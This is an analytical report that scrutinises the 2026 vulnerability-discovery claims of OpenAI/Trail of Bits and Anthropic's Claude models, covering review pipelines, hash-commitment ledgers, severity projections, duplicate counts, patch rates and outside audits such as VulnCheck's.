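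In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects. They counted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and filed 51 issues, which are entries in a project's public list of problems. Maintainers merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Trail of Bits published a list with links to every item, so readers could check what happened to each one.

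The list's pull requests and issues overlap, so adding them together would count some problems twice. For example, it includes both an issue the engineers filed about how the library go-jose handles blank spaces in its input and the merged change that fixed it. Maintainers, rather than Trail of Bits, wrote nine of the 37 merged changes. Eight of those were in aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers fixed all eight privately reported problems within hours. If anything, this is better evidence that the problems were real, because volunteers would be unlikely to rush to fix problems they didn't believe in.

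Go's maintainers, however, had asked for issues without patches. The engineers filed 18, more than a third of the week's total, and all were still open when Trail of Bits updated the list on 22 June.

Much of the work did not fix vulnerabilities. Ten of the 37 merges went to crypto-bigint, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Trail of Bits described these as correctness fixes and later rated the problems low or informational. At python.org, one merge added a tool that checks the project's automated workflows for security problems, and another corrected some cleanup code. Judging by their titles, about a third of the merges were ordinary engineering or minor precautions, though some are hard to classify. Trail of Bits itself wrote that its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes". Its chief executive, Dan Guido, said in a sponsored interview for Risky Bulletin's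 *Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026) that the teams spent as much time on improving projects' design and development processes as on bugs.

The public list also leaves out some of the most important work, because several projects take security reports only through private channels and most of those reports had not been published by the end of the week. An outsider could therefore see many minor bugs while serious vulnerabilities were still secret.

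The companies described the week's total differently. Trail of Bits wrote of "hundreds of discovered bugs". OpenAI wrote of "hundreds of issues for review" in one of its two posts and "hundreds of security issues" in the other. A reader who saw only the last phrase would probably think it meant hundreds of vulnerabilities.

Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before sending it to a maintainer. OpenAI acknowledged that this was necessary because its models also produce "a high volume of false positives", a franker statement than anything in its March post. The week's work shows that OpenAI's models can find real flaws when experts direct and check them. Neither company published how many findings the engineers rejected, so readers cannot tell how often the models are right.

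### The totals by November 2026

In early November 2026, the running count on Trail of Bits' website covered 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. Engineers had written patches for 679 of these issues. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, or 70%, which covered 23% of all reported issues. The other 207 patches were still open. The tally has no separate category for rejected patches, so the true acceptance rate could be lower than 70%.

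The remaining 1,376 issues are listed as "reported + confirmed" and awaiting a patch, which probably overstates how many were confirmed. On the more detailed dashboard, where the total was 2,036 a week earlier, Trail of Bits calls the same total "potential bugs reported" and notes that it includes reports closed during triage. Since the categories add up exactly to the total, the closed reports must be in one of them, most likely among the issues awaiting a patch. Some of those issues may never be patched because the maintainers decided that nothing was wrong.

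The dashboard also lists individual items with their severity, and many are low, informational or undetermined. Scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network traffic, has more listed items than any other project. Some of its entries look like repeats. For example, "Partial TLS record headers halt TCPSession capture" is rated high, and "Partial TLS record header closes stateful capture" is rated medium. These may be separate flaws, or one flaw that two searches found and rated differently.

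Maintainers' comments on the Trail of Bits site are very positive. One wrote that the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had recently had a security audit and "countless people" had already searched it with AI. Another wrote that all the findings were correct and came with patches that needed only minor changes, whereas other AI-generated reports usually described a real bug but misunderstood the project's security model. Unlike the 92% benchmark and the count of 10,561 findings, these comments show how the people who had to deal with the reports judged them. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, and they concern a service in which an expert spends a week on one project, so a customer who runs Codex Security alone may have a different experience.

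## What evidence came with Anthropic's claims of 500, thousands and ten thousand flaws?

As Anthropic's claims grew between February and May 2026, the evidence for them got thinner. In February it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws, all of which, according to Anthropic, people had confirmed. In April it claimed "thousands" for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, but that figure was mostly a projection from 198 reviewed reports. In May it claimed more than ten thousand for a group of organisations that were using Mythos Preview, and did not say who, if anyone, had reviewed the findings.

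### February: more than 500

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and gave the figure of 500 flaws to Axios first. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found the flaws in open-source libraries "with little to no prompting". Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described the search in a post the same day.

The researchers put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them and no custom software to guide its search. They wanted to know what the model could do without such help.

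The researchers concentrated on memory corruption, such as the bad write in Heron, the invented image library. These errors are fairly easy to confirm because they often crash the program, and the tool AddressSanitizer catches many of those that don't. This choice makes the figure of 500 more believable, but the figure is little evidence of how well Opus 4.6 could find other kinds of flaw, such as a faulty password check.

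Many crashes are not serious vulnerabilities, so the researchers had Claude criticise its own findings, remove duplicates and rank what was left. Anthropic's security staff then validated each flaw in the first batch and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers. The 500 are therefore confirmed findings, further through review than the 10,561 that OpenAI announced a month later. But Carlini and colleagues did not say how many findings the reviewers rejected, what severity scale they used, or whether a person or the model rated a flaw "high".

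The post described three of the flaws:

- In Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, Claude first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It then read the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix. It found one.
- In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for functions that programmers often misuse and found code that joined pieces of text without properly checking that the result would fit. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because so many conditions had to hold first.
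- CGIF, a library for GIF images, assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Claude worked out that the compression method can occasionally make data larger, which would overflow the space that CGIF had set aside.

The CGIF flaw is probably the best evidence among the three examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that a fuzzer could run every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the flaw, because triggering it takes a particular sequence of operations. But they chose the examples to show the advantages of language models over other tools, so these flaws may not be typical of the 500.

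Those three were also the only flaws that a reader could identify on the day of publication, about 0.6% of the total. Maintainers had patched all three, so anyone could look up the changed code. The post did not give CVE numbers, name the other projects or include hash commitments for the remaining flaws. Anthropic wrote that some flaws had gone undetected for decades, but did not give the age of any of the three. It had only begun to report the rest, so many maintainers probably did not know about them either.

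In the post, Anthropic didn't give the number of projects it had searched, the number of flaws it had reported or the number that maintainers had patched. Keeping unpatched flaws secret was reasonable, but Anthropic could have done that and still published these numbers.

### April: thousands

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

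Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They ran each project in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. To save time, Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, which reduced duplicates. Finally, another copy read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

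They described three new flaws in detail that readers could look up:

| Project | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Identifier in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine remotely | None |
| FFmpeg, a library for processing video | 16 years | Crash the program | None |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take complete control of a server that shares files over a network | CVE-2026-4747 |

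The FreeBSD flaw was the most serious and the easiest to check, and it was the only one of the model's own discoveries for which the post gave a CVE number. The public record confirms that the flaw exists, but it can't confirm the more striking claim that the model found it and wrote a working exploit without human help after the first prompt. An outside security company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

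The FFmpeg flaw is impressive mainly because it was hard to find. Anthropic said in its announcement that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not critical and would be difficult to turn into a working exploit.

The post also pointed to a recent patch for one of the Linux kernel flaws and mentioned three other flaws fixed in FFmpeg 8.1. Including these, readers could trace fewer than ten of the thousands of flaws Anthropic claimed.

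The size of the claim is plausible. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the one in the table. If "several dozen" means about 40, each cost roughly $500. At that price, Anthropic could easily have afforded thousands. It is harder to know how many of the claimed flaws were real and as serious as the model rated them.

### From 198 reports to thousands

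Anthropic extrapolated its claim of thousands from 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Most of the "thousands" were candidate findings, in the terms used for Heron.

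A random sample of 198 would be large enough for a projection like this, and the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between about 84% and 93%. But Anthropic's process was to send contractors the bugs that the model rated most severe, so the 198 may have differed from the rest. For example, the model might be better at recognising an obviously critical flaw than at telling high severity from medium.

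The 89% measures agreement about severity, so it also isn't a true positive rate. Carlini and colleagues did not say how many reports the contractors rejected as wrong, or whether the 198 included any rejected reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly objected that outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms before filtering. It cited research in which similar models detected nearly every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in already-patched code.

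This objection is weaker for memory corruption, which was again the main focus. The team used AddressSanitizer to check each crash and had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg. The objection is stronger for logic flaws, such as a way to log in without a password. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not validate these nearly as well. They reported finding "a large number" of them, but did not say what share of the thousands were logic flaws.

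### Why Anthropic withheld the rest

Anthropic withheld the other flaws because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. To avoid flooding maintainers with bad reports, the company had people check bugs before reporting them, which took time. Carlini and colleagues admitted that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify.

To make up for this, they published 15 hash commitments. These covered reports and exploits for browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a smartphone lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart. Anthropic promised to reveal each document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline would have been 20 August 2026.

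The commitments were an improvement on February's evidence, since they would later let outsiders check that Anthropic had held particular documents in April. But the researchers themselves noted that the files could be empty. The fifteen commitments also covered fewer than fifteen flaws, because some flaws had separate commitments for the report and the exploit, and even fifteen flaws would be well under 1% of "thousands".

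The claim about browsers was especially hard to check. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major browser. Browser makers had not yet patched any of the flaws behind these exploits, so the post gave no technical details. On 7 April, the only evidence readers had for the claim was two hashes.

### May: more than ten thousand

On 22 May, Anthropic published a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), with the same main title as the April announcement. The report put the total at more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in what the company called the most systemically important software in the world.

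The report is inconsistent about who found the roughly ten thousand flaws. The introduction credits "we and our approximately 50 partners", while a later passage credits only the partners and adds that most had each found hundreds in their own software. The later version fits the numbers better. Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects had produced 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. If the total included those, the partners would have found only about 3,800, an average of 76 each, compared with about 200 each if it didn't.

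The partners' total and the open-source scan therefore cover different software, and the partners' total is much harder for outsiders to check. Much of the partners' code is private, and when a company fixes a flaw in a service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and there may never be a public record. Many of the ten thousand flaws could remain impossible to check even after every deadline has passed.

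Anthropic did not say whether the model, the partners' engineers or both rated the severity of the partners' flaws. For the open-source scan, it said that outside firms had reviewed most of a sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and that it had reviewed a few itself. The reviewers upheld a high or critical rating for only 62.4%, which also suggests that the April projection was too optimistic. If the model rated the ten thousand flaws, a similar review might overturn more than a third of the ratings. If the partners' engineers rated them, the ratings could be more reliable than those of outside reviewers, because the engineers know how their companies use the code.

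The total may also include duplicates. Anthropic had said in April that the programme's partners could scan open-source software as well as their own. Two partners that use the same library could find the same flaw, and Anthropic did not say whether it had compared their lists. It also did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

The report contained only one CVE number, for a flaw from the open-source scan in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Anthropic wrote that it could not describe the partners' findings in full without endangering users, and promised much more detail once patches were widely installed. Until then, readers checking the total had to rely on what the partners themselves had published.

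### Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs

Anthropic's most specific example was Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false positive rate better than human testers'.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published four days earlier, contains neither of these numbers and no comparison with human testers, but it explains how the company searched more than fifty of its code repositories. Around fifty agents at a time looked for particular kinds of flaw, other agents tried to disprove what they found, and a later stage checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare set the system to report too much rather than too little.

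The company was enthusiastic about Mythos Preview, finding that it gave clearer instructions for reproducing bugs and made fewer vague claims than earlier models, and that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. But other models had found "a fair number" of the same bugs in the same system, so some of the 2,000 would probably have turned up without Mythos Preview. Those other models mostly fell short at proving that an attacker could use the bugs.

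Cloudflare published fuller figures on 18 June in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). By then, its system had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 survived automatic checks. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

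These figures can't confirm the 2,000 because they cover a longer period and Cloudflare switches between models without saying which one found what. About 39% of the pooled findings were duplicates, even though the system had already removed some at an earlier stage. If other partners gave Anthropic totals that still included such duplicates, the ten thousand could be much too high.

### What other partners published

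Anthropic also quoted Microsoft's prediction that its security patch releases would "continue trending larger for some time". The quotation comes from Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), which does not mention Mythos Preview or give a number of flaws. Microsoft attributed the growth to years of investment and wider use of AI, and wrote that it was "not driven by any one model". Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits the company's own scanning system, which runs more than 100 specialised agents on a mixture of models, with finding flaws, four of them critical.

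The size of Microsoft's releases is a poor measure of Mythos Preview's contribution. Krebs on Security (2026) called the May release a "welcome respite" after April, when Microsoft fixed a near-record 167 flaws. Anthropic said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Oracle announced that it would start issuing critical patches monthly in May. Anyone can check that schedule, but it doesn't show how many flaws the model found.

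Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products, gave the account that is easiest to check. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 13 May that the company had scanned more than 130 products. That day's advisories covered 26 CVEs, representing 75 separate issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a usual month. AI models had found most of them. This supports Anthropic's statement that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual.

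A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto Defender's Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, compared Palo Alto Networks' announcement with its public list of advisories and found 23 CVEs dated 13 May instead of 26. Three of the 23 were in a CyberArk product line, although Palo Alto Networks said its total excluded flaws from CyberArk, which it had bought.

flyingpenguin stressed that Palo Alto Networks rated only three of the flaws high and none critical. But the post's own table also lists a CVSS score for each flaw, and the scores tell a different story if one applies the NVD's usual severity bands:

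| Severity | Palo Alto Networks' label | NVD's band for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 17 |
| Medium | 19 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

The company could therefore have added three or 20 of these CVEs to a total of high- and critical-severity flaws, depending on whether it used its own labels or the scores. Anthropic did not say which method any partner used.

Neither number is close to the "hundreds" that Anthropic attributed to most partners, and the advisories covered only 75 issues of all severities. Palo Alto Networks may have been one of the partners that found fewer, or it may have found many more flaws in its cloud products, which it patched separately. The company tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Mythos Preview and did not say which model found which flaw, so even the public CVEs can't be confidently credited to Mythos Preview.

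## How does Anthropic's public ledger work, and what can it prove?

Anthropic published much more evidence for its scan of open-source software than for its partners' ten thousand flaws. On 22 May 2026, the day of the Glasswing progress report, it opened a public dashboard with running totals for each stage between a candidate finding and a fix. The dashboard includes a ledger with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. While a flaw is still secret, its entry shows little more than a hash commitment.

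### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a public standard that produces 512 bits, normally written as 128 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, or to recover a text from its fingerprint except by guessing.

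Suppose a company writes a report in March, and the whole report is "abc". The company publishes the report's SHA-3-512 fingerprint, a string of 128 characters beginning with b751850b1a57, but keeps the text secret. In June, once there is a fix, it publishes the text as well. Anyone can then put "abc" through SHA-3-512 and compare the result with the fingerprint from March. A match shows that the company had exactly this text in March, because changing the report to "abd" in the meantime would have produced a different fingerprint.

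If a report were only three lower-case letters long, an outsider could identify it by hashing all 17,576 possible combinations and seeing which one matched the published hash. Anthropic's texts are much harder to guess, partly because each includes an arbitrary-looking identifier and a time recorded to the second.

According to Anthropic, each hidden text is a structured document with fields for the project, the type of bug, its location in the code, a description, steps for reproducing it, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic sends its report to the maintainers. Anthropic then adds the report's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the project, the type of bug and a link to a "finding card", a page where readers can usually download the hidden text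 and check it against the hash.

Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. Without that rule, a company could commit to a thousand guesses and later show only the correct ones. Wrong guesses should stay visible on the ledger as withdrawn entries, although Anthropic doesn't release the text of entries it withdraws before revealing them.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a text existed, unchanged, when the hash was published, but the text can still be wrong. If a company claimed that Heron, the invented image library, had a flaw where none existed, the hash of that claim would still match. The severity ratings in the document are opinions, and a hash can't show whether they are accurate. It also can't show whether someone else had already reported the flaw, or whether a model or a person found it.

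Each ledger entry has a "date committed", which Anthropic takes from its own records and which can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saved a copy of the page with that hash on it. The two dates can be far apart because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, that the first update after the launch came in late August. A hash that Anthropic computed in June could therefore have stayed out of public view for more than two months.

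Anthropic narrowed its claims about the ledger over time. In May, its *Disclosure ledger* described each hash as "published immediately as proof of possession", and the company wrote on its dashboard that a commitment could prove the date. By November, Anthropic claimed only that readers could check later details against the hashes, which they can.

Three finding cards for the cryptography library wolfSSL show how the system has worked. The first, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*, concerns a flaw that let attackers forge a certain kind of digital signature. Its commitment date is 5 April and its reveal date is 20 May, two days before the ledger opened. Outsiders therefore received the hash and the details of the flaw together, so they can't use the match between them to verify what Anthropic knew in April.

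The hidden text on that card is also nearly empty. The fields for the description, location, technical details and reproduction steps are blank, so the hash covers little more than a one-line title, the project's name and a few labels. It doesn't cover the long technical analysis displayed on the card, which discusses the fix that came out a month after the commitment, according to the card's timeline.

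The second card, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), gives 7 May as the date of the commitment, the report, the maintainers' reply and the patch. Either wolfSSL's developers replied and patched the vulnerability on the day it was reported, or the dates record when somebody updated a database.

The third, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, is for the certificate flaw that Anthropic used as its main example in May. Anthropic is withholding the hidden text because it mentions other findings that are still secret, so nobody outside the company can check the hash. Anthropic had not released the text by 1 December, six months after the card's reveal date.

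The CVE records and wolfSSL's patches show that all three flaws were real, and the hashes add almost nothing to that evidence. The hashes should be more useful for findings that have been on the ledger since May and are still secret, but only if somebody kept a copy of the original page and the hidden texts contain more than a title. Coopersmith's message of 23 May records that the ledger then had 1,611 entries, though it doesn't reproduce the hashes.

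### The projection of nearly 3,900

The dashboard's totals are a different kind of evidence, because no hash lets outsiders recount them. When it opened, Anthropic reported on its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects as follows:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, reviewed | 1,752 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) |
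| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) |

The reviewers rejected 165 findings as wrong. They judged another 493 to be real but only of medium or low severity, so inflated severity ratings were more common than false alarms.

Anthropic then projected that the model was "on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900" high- or critical-severity flaws. The calculation is 6,202 × 0.624, or about 3,870. It applies the confirmation rate from the 1,752 reviewed findings to the 4,450 that nobody had reviewed. The total combines 1,094 confirmed flaws with about 2,780 projected from the unreviewed findings.

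If the reviewers had picked the 1,752 at random, this would be a good estimate, and the true number would very likely be between about 3,750 and 4,000. Anthropic did not describe them as a random sample, and it has said that it prioritises the most serious findings. The order of review can matter a lot because a critical finding lowered by one level is still high and counts towards the total, while a high finding lowered by one level no longer counts. If the reviewers started with the critical findings, their 62.4% rate could be too high for the rest. If only half of the unreviewed findings held up, the total would be about 3,300, and at 40% about 2,900.

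Later reviews support part of the projection. By 26 August, reviewers had examined another 3,108 findings of all severities and judged 2,850 of them valid (91.7%), slightly above the rate in May. So the first batch doesn't seem to have had unusually few false alarms, although by then the dashboard also covered findings from other Claude models. These figures don't show whether reviewers confirmed the severity ratings as often.

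The dashboard also has a table comparing Claude's severity ratings with the outside firms', and it appears to contradict the 62.4%. In the November version, Claude had rated 1,430 of the listed findings high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 (96%) of them were. The most likely explanation is that the table covers only the 1,868 reviewed findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with serious flaws first. A finding that a firm rejected, or downgraded so far that nobody planned to report it, would normally be missing. Across the whole table, the ratings matched exactly for 88% of findings and were within one level for 98%. These rates are almost the same as for the 198 reports behind April's claim of "thousands", and those reports may have had the same bias.

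In May, the dashboard counted 1,900 findings as reviewed. Only about 150 of these came from the 16,817 that the model had rated medium or low, so less than 1% of that group had been reviewed. The dashboard's true positive rate of 90.8% was therefore very weak evidence about the accuracy of the medium and low findings, which made up nearly three quarters of the candidates.

### The figures for November

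The ledger's most recent update is dated 2 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted that update's figures on 30 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
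| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories or identifiers | 88 | 733 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. In May, Anthropic counted only what Mythos Preview had found since February, while the November figures include other Claude models and go back to November 2025. The last row also counts different things. In May, Anthropic counted 88 patched flaws that had an advisory or a CVE. In November, it counted 733 identifiers (230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs), whether or not the flaws had patches. Because one flaw can have both a CVE and a GHSA, the 733 could cover as few as about 500 flaws.

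Anthropic states at the top of the November dashboard that it has disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. But 3,225 of them, or 63%, went to the maintainers without outside review. In the terms used for Heron, these are candidates, and the other 1,862 are confirmed findings. Most of the candidates may well be real, but the 94.2% rate doesn't cover them.

In May, the dashboard labeled the direct reports as sent to maintainers "at their request". By November, Anthropic had removed that phrase from the label. The explanation underneath now lists maintainers' requests as one situation in which Anthropic skips the outside check, which implies there are others.

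Some of the direct reports were also repeats. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) describes the October launch of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. At the launch, Anthropic said maintainers who wanted bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. Less than a month later, the dashboard listed only 3,225 direct reports.

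Anthropic says three totals, including the one for direct reports, fell in the November update because many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings and it had withdrawn others. On 2 November, the ledger marked 1,654 entries as duplicates. Adding these to the 3,225 gives 4,879, close to the earlier figure. If most of the duplicates were direct reports, about a third of the unreviewed reports that volunteers received described a flaw Anthropic had already counted elsewhere.

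Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the total downwards and saying why. The correction also shows that the count of reported vulnerabilities had been too high for some time. Outsiders could hardly have known this, because they can't tell from the hashes whether two secret findings describe the same flaw. Even slightly different descriptions of one flaw have completely different hashes. The projection of nearly 3,900 may include repeats for the same reason.

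The firms judged 6,009 of Anthropic's findings valid, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the other 4,147 are probably duplicates or known flaws that need no report, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it has not yet reported because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described people's capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. These figures suggest a second bottleneck after validation, when somebody has to write to a project and help it with the fix.

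The count of 629 fixes is also disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger marked only 217 entries as fixed on the same day.

### What the 94.2% measures

The true positive rate of 94.2% is the 6,009 valid findings divided by the 6,376 that the firms reviewed. The valid findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

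Suppose a firm reviews ten findings in Heron and judges nine real. Two of the nine are already on the volunteers' list, and one is in a part of the library that no program uses. Anthropic's rate would be 90%, but the volunteers would learn of only six flaws they needed to fix.

Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes in both directions. It calls the number of valid findings only "one proxy for impact" and says the number of patches is a more reliable one, although patches take a long time to appear.

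A finding can also be marked valid before anyone has reproduced it. Anthropic says in its general description of the process that the firms reproduce each issue. But the card for the wolfSSL signature flaw records a verdict of "true positive" for a finding that came from static analysis (studying the code without running it) and that nobody had yet reproduced in a running program. The verdict was right in this case, because wolfSSL's developers accepted the flaw and fixed it. It is unknown how often the firms rely only on reading the code.

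The increase in the rate from 91.4% to 94.2% since the summer is poor evidence that the models became more accurate. On 26 August, the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 valid ones, so reviewers had rejected 432. On 2 November, the same subtraction gives 367. Reviewing more findings can't reduce the number already rejected, so Anthropic must have changed some verdicts or removed some rejected findings from the count, perhaps when it cleaned up the duplicates. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains the three totals that fell but doesn't mention this change.

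### Why so few patches?

The number of fixes drew criticism as soon as the dashboard opened. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

Anthropic had given three reasons for the low patch count in May. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window, so many more patches would arrive soon. The count was probably too low, because some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory and Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those fixes. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

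Later patch counts partly test the first reason. The 90-day window for every flaw reported by 22 May had passed by 20 August, and on 26 August, according to Garrity, the dashboard showed 421 patches, more than four times as many as in May. Anthropic was right that many patches were on the way, but the early date explains only part of the shortfall. Even if all 421 had gone to the 1,596 findings reported by May, they would have covered only 26% of them, and the 629 patches in November would have covered 39%. Duplicates among the 1,596 would make these shares somewhat too low, but patches for flaws reported after May make them too high, probably by more.

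Anthropic also wrote in May that high- or critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched bugs, which in the first months of a programme are mostly the ones that were quick to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported. If they patch the other 455, the average will rise.

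The claim about overloaded maintainers is plausible, but waiting won't show whether it is true. Anthropic supports it by pointing to companies that used its Claude Security product on their own code and patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes this largely to their not depending on volunteers. It gave no severities for those flaws, so they may have been easier to fix.

In the May figures, maintainers had patched 14% of the reported bugs in the high and critical group, but only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Busy volunteers may have dealt with the worst flaws first, or they may have thought the minor reports were wrong or not worth fixing, which would reflect badly on the reports. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, which also fits both explanations. Outsiders would need to know how many reports maintainers had rejected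 to tell the two apart, but the dashboard's totals include only replies and fixes.

More time will help outsiders find silent fixes only if Anthropic publishes the findings. While an entry is just a hash, nobody else knows which project's code to look at. Once the project and the location are public, anyone can check whether the faulty code is still there. On 16 November, Anthropic announced another 30 days for maintainers to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. It said it would then publish the reports on the dashboard, starting on 1 January 2027. Outsiders should then be able to look for silent fixes to these flaws themselves instead of relying on Claude's search.

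## What did outsiders find when they checked Anthropic's totals?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, ran the longest outside check, publishing a series of analyses between April and November 2026. He found 442 CVEs that he could credit to Anthropic and concluded that the company's figures did not add up. Some of his objections misread Anthropic's terms, but several have held up. His counts leave out most of the flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) looked for those flaws in public records and found that firms with access to Mythos Preview started disclosing many more.

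VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its posts with advertisements for its products. Cornelißen (2026) compares VulnCheck's November figures with Anthropic's dashboard in *Glasswing*, an article for a German website. He thinks VulnCheck's commercial interest explains the sharp tone but does not make the numbers wrong. He has an interest too, since he runs a small AI bug-finding project. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment on the November analysis when *Infosecurity Magazine* covered it, so the replies to Garrity come mostly from Anthropic's published definitions and from Cornelißen.

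### From 40 CVEs to 442

Anthropic's April announcement did not include a list of CVEs, so Garrity searched the whole CVE database for the word "Anthropic". VulnCheck published the result on 15 April. Of the 75 records that contained the word, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or an outside firm working with them.

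Of these 40 flaws, 28 were in Firefox, and Mozilla had published them in February and March, before Project Glasswing began. Garrity could tie only one CVE to Glasswing by name, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in detail. Garrity's count fairly measured how much of the claim of "thousands" an outsider could look up that week, but it was a poor guide to what the model had found, because most of the flaws were still secret. A search of CVE credits also could not find the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, for which Anthropic had given no CVE numbers. Credits are also inconsistent, because each organisation that assigns CVEs decides how to fill in that field.

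Garrity later widened his search to GitHub advisories, Linux kernel commits and Anthropic's ledger, and he reads advisories by hand to catch flaws the searches miss. His count reached 126 in late July and 442 on 9 November. According to VulnCheck, those 442 are about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published so far in 2026 and average 63 a month since Glasswing began. The monthly figure is slightly too high because it includes the 40 CVEs from before mid-April, and without them it is about 57.

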